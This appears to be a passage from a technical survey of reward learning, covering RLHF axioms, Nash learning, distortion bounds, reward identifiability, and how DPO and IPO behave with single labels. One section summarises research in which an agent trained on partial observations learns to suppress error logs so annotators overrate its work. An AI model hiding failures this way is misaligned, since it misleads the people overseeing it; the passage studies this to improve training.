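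According to the literature review in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF is Condorcet consistent when a single annotator labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda theorem because, if the data contain every pair once, each observed win rate is 0 or 1, so a response that beats all its rivals necessarily has the highest average. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, so the guarantee applies to the labels rather than the population. The same review reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) can enforce Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss.

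### Splitting the error between representation and aggregation

Axioms concern a fixed list of responses, whereas a reward model built on an embedding has to give two responses the same score if their embeddings are identical. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* gives an exact formula for the excess logistic loss of such a model:

excess loss = E[ KL(p̄ ‖ p̃) ] + E[ KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)) ].

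Here p̄ is the pooled win rate for a pair, p̃ is the average of p̄ over all pairs with the same embedding, and Δr is the difference in reward. The first term, the representation error, comes from merging different responses. The second term, the aggregation error, remains because no single score fits the averaged preferences.

Suppose preferences form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If an embedding merges A and C, every p̃ equals one half, because B loses to A as often as it beats C. Equal scores fit these probabilities perfectly, so the entire excess loss of 0.038 is representation error. If an embedding separates all three responses, there is no representation error, but the best scores are still equal, so the excess loss is still 0.038 and all of it is aggregation error.

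The paper extends the formula to DPO and proves lower bounds on the two terms that move in opposite directions as the embedding becomes finer. In its experiments on synthetic preferences, jokes and types of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. Limited data or imperfect fitting is a more likely cause of that minimum than the formula, which can't explain it alone. If the score may be any function of the embedding, a finer embedding can reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with unlimited data the best total loss can't rise as the embedding becomes finer.

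### Nash learning from human feedback

Instead of assigning scores, a developer can look for a policy that does well in direct comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then define a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response wins:

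maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The game is symmetric, so a solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. In practice, each player's payoff also includes a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026).

In the two-group example, the equilibrium without penalties always gives B, because B beats both alternatives. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium mixes answers instead. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people. One type always chooses B over A, another A over C, and the last C over B, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. If their shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, B beats A 65% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5% of the time. The equilibrium gives A and B with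 probability 0.35 each and C with probability 0.30. A reward model fitted to equally common pairs ranks A first, so a policy that maximises this reward without a penalty always answers A. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the reward-maximising policy always answers B, but the equilibrium probabilities shift only slightly, to 0.32 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.36 for C.

Finding the equilibrium takes more work than running DPO because the policy has to generate responses during training and needs an opponent. The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues uses a mixture of the current and initial policies as the opponent, which avoids storing earlier versions. They prove that it converges for tabular policies, but their analysis assumes that the preference model is known, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, so it leaves out errors in learning that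 model. Swamy and colleagues' *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the symmetry of the game to let one policy play against its own samples. Selecting among responses also takes more evaluations with pairwise judgements, since comparing every pair of 500 candidates takes 124,750 evaluations, while scoring each candidate takes 500.

### Distortion

An equilibrium that wins most comparisons could still serve people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter b, which they write as β, measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer and has nothing to do with the KL weight. The *distortion* of a method is the worst case, over all populations, reference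 policies and KL limits, of

(highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit) / (average utility of the learned policy).

A distortion of 2 means the learned policy can deliver as little as half of the achievable average. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least (1 − o(1))b, at most O(b²) | at least e^Ω(b); unbounded for some correlated choices of pairs |
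| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))b | (½ + o(1))b |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least (½ + o(1))b | at least (½ + o(1))b |

The o(1) terms vanish as b grows, O(b²) means growth no faster than a multiple of b², and e^Ω(b) means exponential growth. RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis treats one prompt at a time and lets the policy take any form. The exact distortion for Nash learning is (b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)). If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, b is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of the Nash learning formula, or about 5.5 in this example.

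No method can avoid the factor of 2.34 when each user labels only one pair. Suppose 2.3% of users assign utility 1 to response A and 0 to everything else, while the rest assign 0 to A and 0.01 to every other response. The two groups then exactly offset each other, so the labels split evenly on every pair. A has 2.34 times the average utility of any other response, but the data can't distinguish it from the others.

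Nash learning attains this minimum because the equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues relate that win rate to average utilities by bounding the logistic curve between straight lines, which introduces a factor of 2.34. The factor enters twice in the corresponding argument for RLHF, because both the chosen response and the best one must be compared with the responses in the data.

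The exponential bound comes instead from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, but the reference policy almost always gives A or B. Most users get a small benefit from A and none from B, while a tiny minority values only B. The minority's votes can lift B's win rate against C slightly above A's, and because A and B are rarely compared directly, the fit ranks B above A. The KL limit prevents the policy from moving to C, so it settles on B. At b = 10, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough, and the average utility can be about 500 times too low. But C then has to appear in the comparisons at least 21,000 times as often as A or B. Many near-copies of C would have the same effect as one very common response.

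It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training. Developers often collect comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy, which removes the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how much distortion RLHF has in that case. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, and the few measurements on human ratings are much lower. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and used held-out ratings to measure utility. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. A policy that could give different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method approaches the optimal bound in every group at once, even when groups overlap, provided the developer specifies the groups in advance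 and knows who belongs to them.

### What more labels per person would reveal

A pooled win rate of 60% can come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, or from one in which 60% of people almost always choose A and 40% almost always choose B. With one anonymous label per person, the two populations produce identical data, but their average utilities can differ because those who choose B may have far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of average utilities from such data, however many comparisons it receives.

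Having each person label the same pair twice would distinguish these populations. If everyone independently chooses A 60% of the time, a person's two answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If people have firm but opposite preferences, the two answers almost always agree. In general, the rate at which both answers favour A equals the average of p², where p is an individual's probability of choosing A. More labels per person give the averages of higher powers of p, which show more about how p varies between people. Annotators who remember their earlier answers would distort these estimates, because even an indifferent person would look consistent.

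Shirali and colleagues use paired labels from the same annotator to correct DPO. The correction is approximate because the average reward gap is the average of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is an annotator's probability of preferring the first response, and the averages of finitely many powers of p don't determine that quantity exactly. They also consider a much richer dataset in which every type of user labels every pair. A DPO-style loss can then recover the policy that maximises the penalised average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the rest. Using them requires a separate reward model for each type, which gives up much of DPO's simplicity.

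Extra labels don't necessarily lower the distortion either. In the example with evenly split pairs, they could reveal the minority that cares only about A, because the same people would choose A repeatedly. But a slight change to the example makes A lose the majority vote against every alternative. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to any method that gives a response that loses every such vote no more than an equal share of the probability, which includes both RLHF and Nash learning. To do better, a method would sometimes have to favour a response that most people vote against.

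## What comparisons reveal about the reward

Even if one annotator followed Bradley-Terry exactly and judged every pair of responses so often that the win rates contained no error, the data would leave part of the reward unknown. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons identify a reward only up to certain changes, some of which do not affect the trained policy, while others alter it completely.

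### The missing constant

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt, and define a second reward r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) + c(x) − r(x,y₂) − c(x) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂),

so both rewards predict the same win rate for every pair. Under these ideal conditions nothing else is lost. The logistic function is one-to-one, so the win rates reveal every difference in reward, and two rewards with the same differences can differ only by a constant for each prompt.

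The optimal policy doesn't depend on that constant. In the closed form, the shift multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), for every response, and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves both facts and treats all rewards that differ by a function of the prompt as one equivalence class.

The constant can still affect training before the policy reaches the optimum. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a prompt-dependent constant c(x) to the reward leaves DPO's updates unchanged but alters PPO's. Until PPO's value network has learned the constant, every response to a prompt with a large c(x) seems better than expected.

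Other uses of a reward do depend on the constant. It affects which answers are withheld when a system withholds any answer scoring below zero, and it affects the result when a developer takes the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score. Adding those two scores causes no problem, because their constants sum to another term that depends only on the prompt. Adding rewards over a conversation does cause a problem, because the first reply influences what the user writes next, and so the constant for the second prompt becomes part of the return on the first reply.

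Filtering a dataset also compares scores between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled 1,512 rated responses to 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

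Three of the six models had trained on pairwise preferences, and these lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their constants therefore carried useful information, even though a pairwise loss has zero gradient for a uniform shift of a prompt's scores, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves. The information probably came from generalisation through the network's shared parameters. A network that learns to penalise a fault when comparing responses to one prompt will also give low scores to a prompt where every response has that fault.

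Absolute ratings can supply the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. The squared error between rewards and ratings for a group of responses to one prompt splits into an error within the group and the squared difference between the average reward and the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the second term. Including it raised the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points, but accuracy on pairs within a prompt was slightly lower, at 75.3% compared with 76.1% without it.

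### Scale and noise

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural unit. Write u for the annotators' utility and k for their reliability, which was b in the discussion of distortion:

P(a beats b) = σ( k · [u(a) − u(b)] ).

The win rate determines only the product of k and u, so doubling k has the same effect on the data as doubling u. This is not visible in the usual formula, which sets k to 1. Sun and colleagues likewise note that the size of the annotators' noise can be absorbed into the utilities.

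The value of β then has no fixed meaning either. In the example of the South African president, the reference policy gave the correct answer (a) with probability 0.2, and 80% of annotators preferred it. Suppose the true reward gap stays at ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and only the annotators' reliability changes.

| Reliability k | Win rate of a | Fitted reward gap | π(a) at β = 1 | β that gives π(a) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
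| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.386 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.773 | 0.800 | 2 |

The policy depends on label reliability k and penalty strength β only through their ratio, so more reliable labels have the same effect as a smaller penalty. A β that worked on one dataset may be far too weak or too strong on another, even if the annotators want the same things. If reliability varies between prompts, the policy will also stay closer to the reference on subjects that annotators find hard to judge. Adding rewards is risky for the same reason. If the safety annotators are three times as reliable as the helpfulness annotators, an equally weighted sum gives safety three times the intended weight.

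When all annotators prefer response a, their choices don't show how much better it is. Noisier choices would reveal more, because Bradley-Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. A win rate of 1 could come from a slight improvement that everyone notices or from an enormous one. In both cases the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy always gives a, whatever the value of β.

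Other signals can provide some of the missing information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time annotators take to decide, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. But some people are quicker than others, and long texts take longer to read. The method therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within similar groups, such as one annotator's labels, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. In simulations, it matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Such rankings can show that one reward gap is larger than another, but the unit of reward remains arbitrary.

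### Unlinked groups of responses

Return to the case in which annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups. Suppose they judge each pair four times, with A and C each winning three. The fitted gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 in both pairs, and the scores

A = 1.099,  B = 0,  C = 1.099 + t,  D = t

fit equally well for every value of t. This shift doesn't cancel in the policy, because it applies to only some of the responses to the prompt. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.375 if t = 0, 0.714 if t = −3 and 0.036 if t = 3.

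One comparison between the groups isn't enough to fix this. If C beats B once, increasing t always makes the data more probable, so t has no finite estimate. Butler and Whelan analyse such cases, in which some estimated probabilities go to 0 or 1, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. If A also beats D once, the estimate exists. A and C then both score ln 4 ≈ 1.386, B and D score 0, and the optimal policy gives A and C a probability of 0.4 each.

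Suppose each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. The resulting graph is *strongly connected* if the arrows lead from any response to any other, possibly through intermediate responses. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that strong connectivity is necessary and sufficient for a unique maximum-likelihood estimate, once a constraint such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero has fixed the overall constant. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with proving this general condition.

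Public leaderboards for chatbots meet this condition easily. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In preference datasets for training, each response usually appears in a single pair, so the graph splits into isolated pieces. If every response had its own free score, no finite estimate would exist.

Reward models avoid this by computing scores from features that many responses share, so a comparison on one prompt provides evidence about responses to others. However, Liu and colleagues point out that for a linear reward, comparisons identify only the weights that affect reward differences between the compared responses. If both responses in every pair are in the same language, for example, the data don't determine the weight on a feature that records the language.

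### Comparing answers to different prompts

An annotator could also compare responses to different prompts, for example by judging whether the answer about the South African president answers its question better than some poem fulfills a request for a poem. Enough comparisons linking prompts in this way would identify the differences between the constants c(x), leaving a single undetermined constant for the whole reward. Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, which is that they should produce more accurate labels.

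Sun and colleagues' argument relies on labeling mistakes becoming rarer as the gap in quality between two answers widens, as they do under Bradley-Terry. One model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, whereas its answers to different prompts also differ because it handles some prompts better than others. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs have a larger expected gap when scores within a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution. They also prove that cross-prompt pairs are labeled more accurately for a broader class of distributions with a single symmetric peak, provided accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

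Suppose scores within a prompt have a variance of 1 and annotators have a reliability of 1. Then about 67.5% of labels on same-prompt pairs are correct. If the prompts' average scores also have a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, 72.5% of labels on cross-prompt pairs are correct.

More accurate labels are not necessarily more useful, since an easy cross-prompt comparison may mostly reflect the difference between the prompts. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training reward models on 40,000 comparisons of each kind and repeating their best-of-500 test, which the constants do not affect. The models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better. The gain was large when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, but it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst.

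The annotator was again an existing reward model, which scores every response with a number, so it can compare a fact with a poem as easily as it compares two poems. People may have no stable preference between a fact and a poem, or may just favour the subject they find more interesting, in which case the comparisons would identify the appeal of the prompt. The standard DPO loss also can't use these labels. When the two responses answer different prompts x₁ and x₂, the term β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) remains in the difference of rewards, and DPO has no estimate of it.

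### Rewards for steps and trajectories

In general reinforcement learning, an agent earns a reward at every step, and annotators compare *trajectories*, or whole sequences of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where R is the reward for moving from one state to the next and γ is a discount factor below 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to R would leave the results of even unlimited comparisons unchanged.

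The central one is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, all returns shift by −k, so every comparison stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this *k-initial* shaping.

| What annotators compare | What remains unknown about R |
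|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise | k-initial shaping, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least the above and the scale |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | Exactly k-initial shaping, scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |

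The first row is so favourable because fragments include single steps and the empty trajectory, whose return is zero by definition, so comparing a step with the empty trajectory fixes the step's reward on an absolute scale. The noisy cases also assume the annotators' reliability is known. In the lottery row, the size of preferences can be learned even from an annotator who makes no mistakes, because a choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C shows how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between B and C.

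For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action is a token. Shaping then moves reward between the tokens of a response without changing the total, so comparisons of whole responses cannot determine how much reward each token should get. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ can also take a different value at each prompt, which again adds a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x.

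Skalse and colleagues judge a data source by its intended use. The data are sufficient if all the rewards that fit them lead to the same result. Shaping does not change which policies are optimal, but a ranking of trajectories alone may not be enough to identify an optimal policy when actions have random effects. If the agent later moves to an environment where it can take steps that were previously unreachable, the data contain no information about the reward for those steps.

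### When annotators see only part of what happened

All of these results assume that annotators see the whole trajectory. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an agent is supposed to install software, and the annotator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log with no message might mean that the agent never attempted the installation or hid a failure.

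For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An attempt with errors left visible is worth 0.5 on average, and one with errors suppressed is worth 0. Suppose also that the annotator thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means no attempt was made, and so values it at −0.6. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, and RLHF trains the agent to do it. Suppression looks like the best choice until the annotator puts the chance of a concealed failure above about 83%.

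Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns how good a trajectory looks under the annotator's beliefs. They assume that each state always produces the same observation. If one policy looks best to the annotator but does not maximize the true return, and another maximizes the true return but does not look best, the first must show at least one of two faults relative to the second. *Deceptive inflation* means that it increases the annotator's average overestimate and looks better. *Overjustification* means that it reduces the average underestimate while lowering the true return, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. The result extends to DPO, which fits its implicit reward to the same judgements.

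A developer who knew exactly what annotators believe after each observation could only partly correct for those beliefs. Comparisons would then determine the return up to a constant and a set of changes that Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The set im Γ contains every return that some reward on states could produce, and ker B contains every change that averages to zero under each of the annotator's beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases, so a return can assign a huge value to success with suppressed errors and still fit them perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is optimal.

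In other cases there is no ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the return. They also tested the correction on four small problems with a simulated annotator. It found the optimal policy in three of them, while the standard method found it in none. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. Real annotators' beliefs are much harder to specify, such as whether they think a citation they had no time to check is genuine.

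### How DPO sets the constant

Because the probabilities of a policy sum to one, the implicit reward r̂ always satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = 1.

The only reward in each equivalence class that meets this condition is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). In the two-answer example, its values were 0.916 and −0.470. The constant is a convention and contains no information from the annotators. If the reference policy had been evenly split, the same preferences would have given 0.470 and −0.916. An implicit reward also can't be positive for every response to a prompt, so DPO doesn't score a prompt with uniformly excellent answers higher overall than one with uniformly bad answers.

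Normalisation supplies one equation per prompt, which removes one unknown constant. If the compared responses form two unlinked groups, there are two constants, and one remains free. A response that appears in no comparison is a group of its own. Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.1, the Zuma answer with 0.4, and a refusal to answer with 0.5. As before, 80% of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, and nobody has compared either with the refusal. With β = 1, all three of these policies minimise the DPO loss:

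| π(refusal) | π(Ramaphosa) | π(Zuma) | r̂(refusal) | r̂(Ramaphosa) | r̂(Zuma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | −3.912 | 1.599 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.916 | −0.470 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.588 | −0.693 | −2.079 |

The data fix the reward gap between the two compared answers at 1.386 in every row, but the reward of the refusal can take any value below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The network's shared parameters and the course of training determine which of these policies results. The effect on quality depends on how well the data cover the responses that the policy produces.

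## What the DPO loss does with finite data

Most of the examples so far used the exact win rate of each compared pair, which real datasets rarely record. Most datasets have one rater per comparison or release only an aggregate verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). A pair on which people would split four to one then looks unanimous, and the logistic loss has no finite minimiser for a unanimous pair.

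### One label per pair

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, write h for the *log-ratio margin*,

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βh), and its slope in the margin h is −βσ(−βh), which is always negative. The loss therefore falls toward zero as the margin widens, without reaching it. If the policy can give each response any probability and no other label conflicts with this one, the loss keeps falling as π(y_l|x) goes to zero. As with any unanimous pair, β does not change this limit, because DPO has no separate penalty term that grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

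If the DPO loss uses the true win rate p, the margin that minimizes it is finite and equals ln(p/(1−p))/β. For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this is (ln 4)/0.1 ≈ 13.9. If the loss uses a single label instead, the minimizing margin is infinite in every row of this table.

| True win rate of the better response | Correct margin at β = 0.1 | Resulting factor on the odds | Chance that one label picks the worse response |
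|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 58 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 1.05 million | 20% |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 6.1 trillion | 5% |

When the better response has a win rate of 0.8, the correct policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other response by a million. A correct label does little harm, because pushing those odds even higher makes no noticeable difference. But one label in five picks the worse response, and training on that label makes the fitted policy eliminate the better one. When the two responses are nearly tied, even a correct label distorts the result badly.

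The bounds of Wills and colleagues exclude pairs on which everyone agrees. If a dataset has only one label per pair and the labels are taken at face value, every pair counts as unanimous.

The margin grows toward infinity slowly, though. When a tabular policy learns from one pair by gradient descent with small, constant steps, reaching a predicted win rate of 0.99 takes 23 times as long as reaching 0.8, and reaching 0.999 takes 229 times as long. Stopping early can therefore leave the margin at a sensible size, but the training loss keeps falling smoothly past the correct margin, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. A real network also shares parameters between pairs, so labels on similar pairs can limit how far each other's margins grow. This effect weakens as the network becomes able to fit every training label.

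### Why a reward model softens the problem

The first stage of RLHF minimises the same logistic loss on the same labels, so an unrestricted reward model would also be pushed towards infinite scores, though in practice it does not reach them. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that developers regularise reward models and so underfit them. They argue that this underfitting is crucial to the final policy because it keeps the reward differences small enough for the KL penalty to have an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

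Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, put a number on the protection. Suppose every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. The policy that maximises the penalised objective does at least as well as the reference policy, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. Therefore

β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] ≤ 2R′,

and the divergence is at most 2R′/β. The bound is loose when β is small. With rewards between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 40, which is enormous. But it is finite, and doubling β halves it, whereas for a single DPO label β has no effect on the limit at all.

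Song and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded rewards by noting that developers commonly clip or normalise a reward model's scores during reinforcement learning. DPO has no natural equivalent. Its implicit reward has an upper limit because no probability exceeds one, but it can fall without limit as π approaches zero. The margin can therefore grow to infinity only if the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

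### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO, the win-rate method mentioned earlier, as a reply to this problem. They start from a family of objectives,

maximise over π:  E[ Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x)) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the average of Ψ over y′ equals r(x,y) minus a constant, so RLHF and DPO belong to the family. The log-odds are unbounded, which leads to strange priorities. Raising a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the objective, more than the 2.20 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

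IPO takes Ψ(q) = q, so the objective is the policy's win rate minus the penalty. The derivation of the loss has five steps and leaves out the prompt.

1. Let g(y) be the average win rate of y against responses from μ. It plays the part of the reward, and it always lies between 0 and 1. By the same closed form as before, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

2. Take logarithms and subtract. The normaliser cancels, so the optimal margin between two responses is h*(y,y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/β, which never exceeds 1/β.

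3. Fit a policy to this equation by minimising the expected squared difference between its margin h(y,y′) and h*(y,y′).

4. The win rates are unknown, so replace g(y) − g(y′) by the label I, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. For a given pair the two quantities have different averages. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss changes only by a constant, because h is a difference of one term for each response and both responses come independently from μ.

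5. Count each comparison in both orders. The preferred response contributes (h − 1/β)² when it comes first and h² when it comes second. The average of these is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

The resulting loss is

L_IPO = E[ ( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

For a single label, the loss is now smallest at a margin of 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1, and rises again if the margin goes further. When labels disagree, the best margin is closer to zero. For example, if 80% of the labels favour one response, the best margin is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

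In the example of the South African president, the reference policy gave the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.2. IPO with β = 0.1 raises this to 0.83 if the labels split four to one, and to 0.97 if a single annotator prefers it. DPO's limit with that single label is 1. (The two methods' β values are not directly comparable, because IPO's reward is a win rate and DPO's is a Bradley-Terry score.)

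The same happens with three responses and one label for each pair, A over B, B over C and A over C. With a uniform reference, DPO moves toward giving A all the probability at every β. IPO gives the three responses 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations of simple bandit problems. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises their result as showing that DPO can be prone to overfitting and that IPO could avoid it.

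But IPO does not correct a wrong label. If the single annotator in the two-answer example prefers the Zuma answer, the probability of the Ramaphosa answer falls from 0.2 to 0.002. With one label per pair, IPO also has the same target for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can fail when coverage is poor.

Another limitation of IPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value but does not keep either probability near its own reference value. Both can fall together, as they can under DPO.

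### How preferred responses lose probability

Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.4 to the preferred response, 0.4 to the rejected one and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no comparison. Training changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899. The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489 at β = 0.1, because the preferred response has gone from being as likely as the rejected one to being 100 times as likely. But the policy now produces the preferred response only a quarter as often as before, and produces the third response about 90% of the time.

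Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. Several groups had already observed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

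The loss permits displacement, but something else has to cause it. In a tabular policy, a gradient step on one pair always raises the probability of the preferred response. Language models behave differently because their responses share parameters. To predict the next token, the network turns the text so far into a vector, the *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the *unembedding*, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. A step that widens the margin between two tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction

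(unembedding of the preferred token) − (unembedding of the rejected token).

This movement changes the score of every other token too, and helps the tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction most.

In an invented example with one-dimensional unembedding vectors, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, so higher values mean more agreement. Their initial probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by a multiple of −1 − (−2) = 1, which is toward agreement. After a move of 2 units, with the unembeddings held fixed, "No" has gone from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 126 times as likely, but its probability has dropped from 0.85 to 0.13, while that of "Yes" has risen to 0.86. This happens because subtracting the vectors cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remaining difference here points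 toward "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single pair of one-token responses. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster when the two tokens' unembeddings have a larger inner product, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with the difference between those two. The proof treats hidden embeddings as free parameters. It describes the change at only one instant of training, so it does not predict the final outcome.

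They tested the prediction on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with another meaning |
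|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

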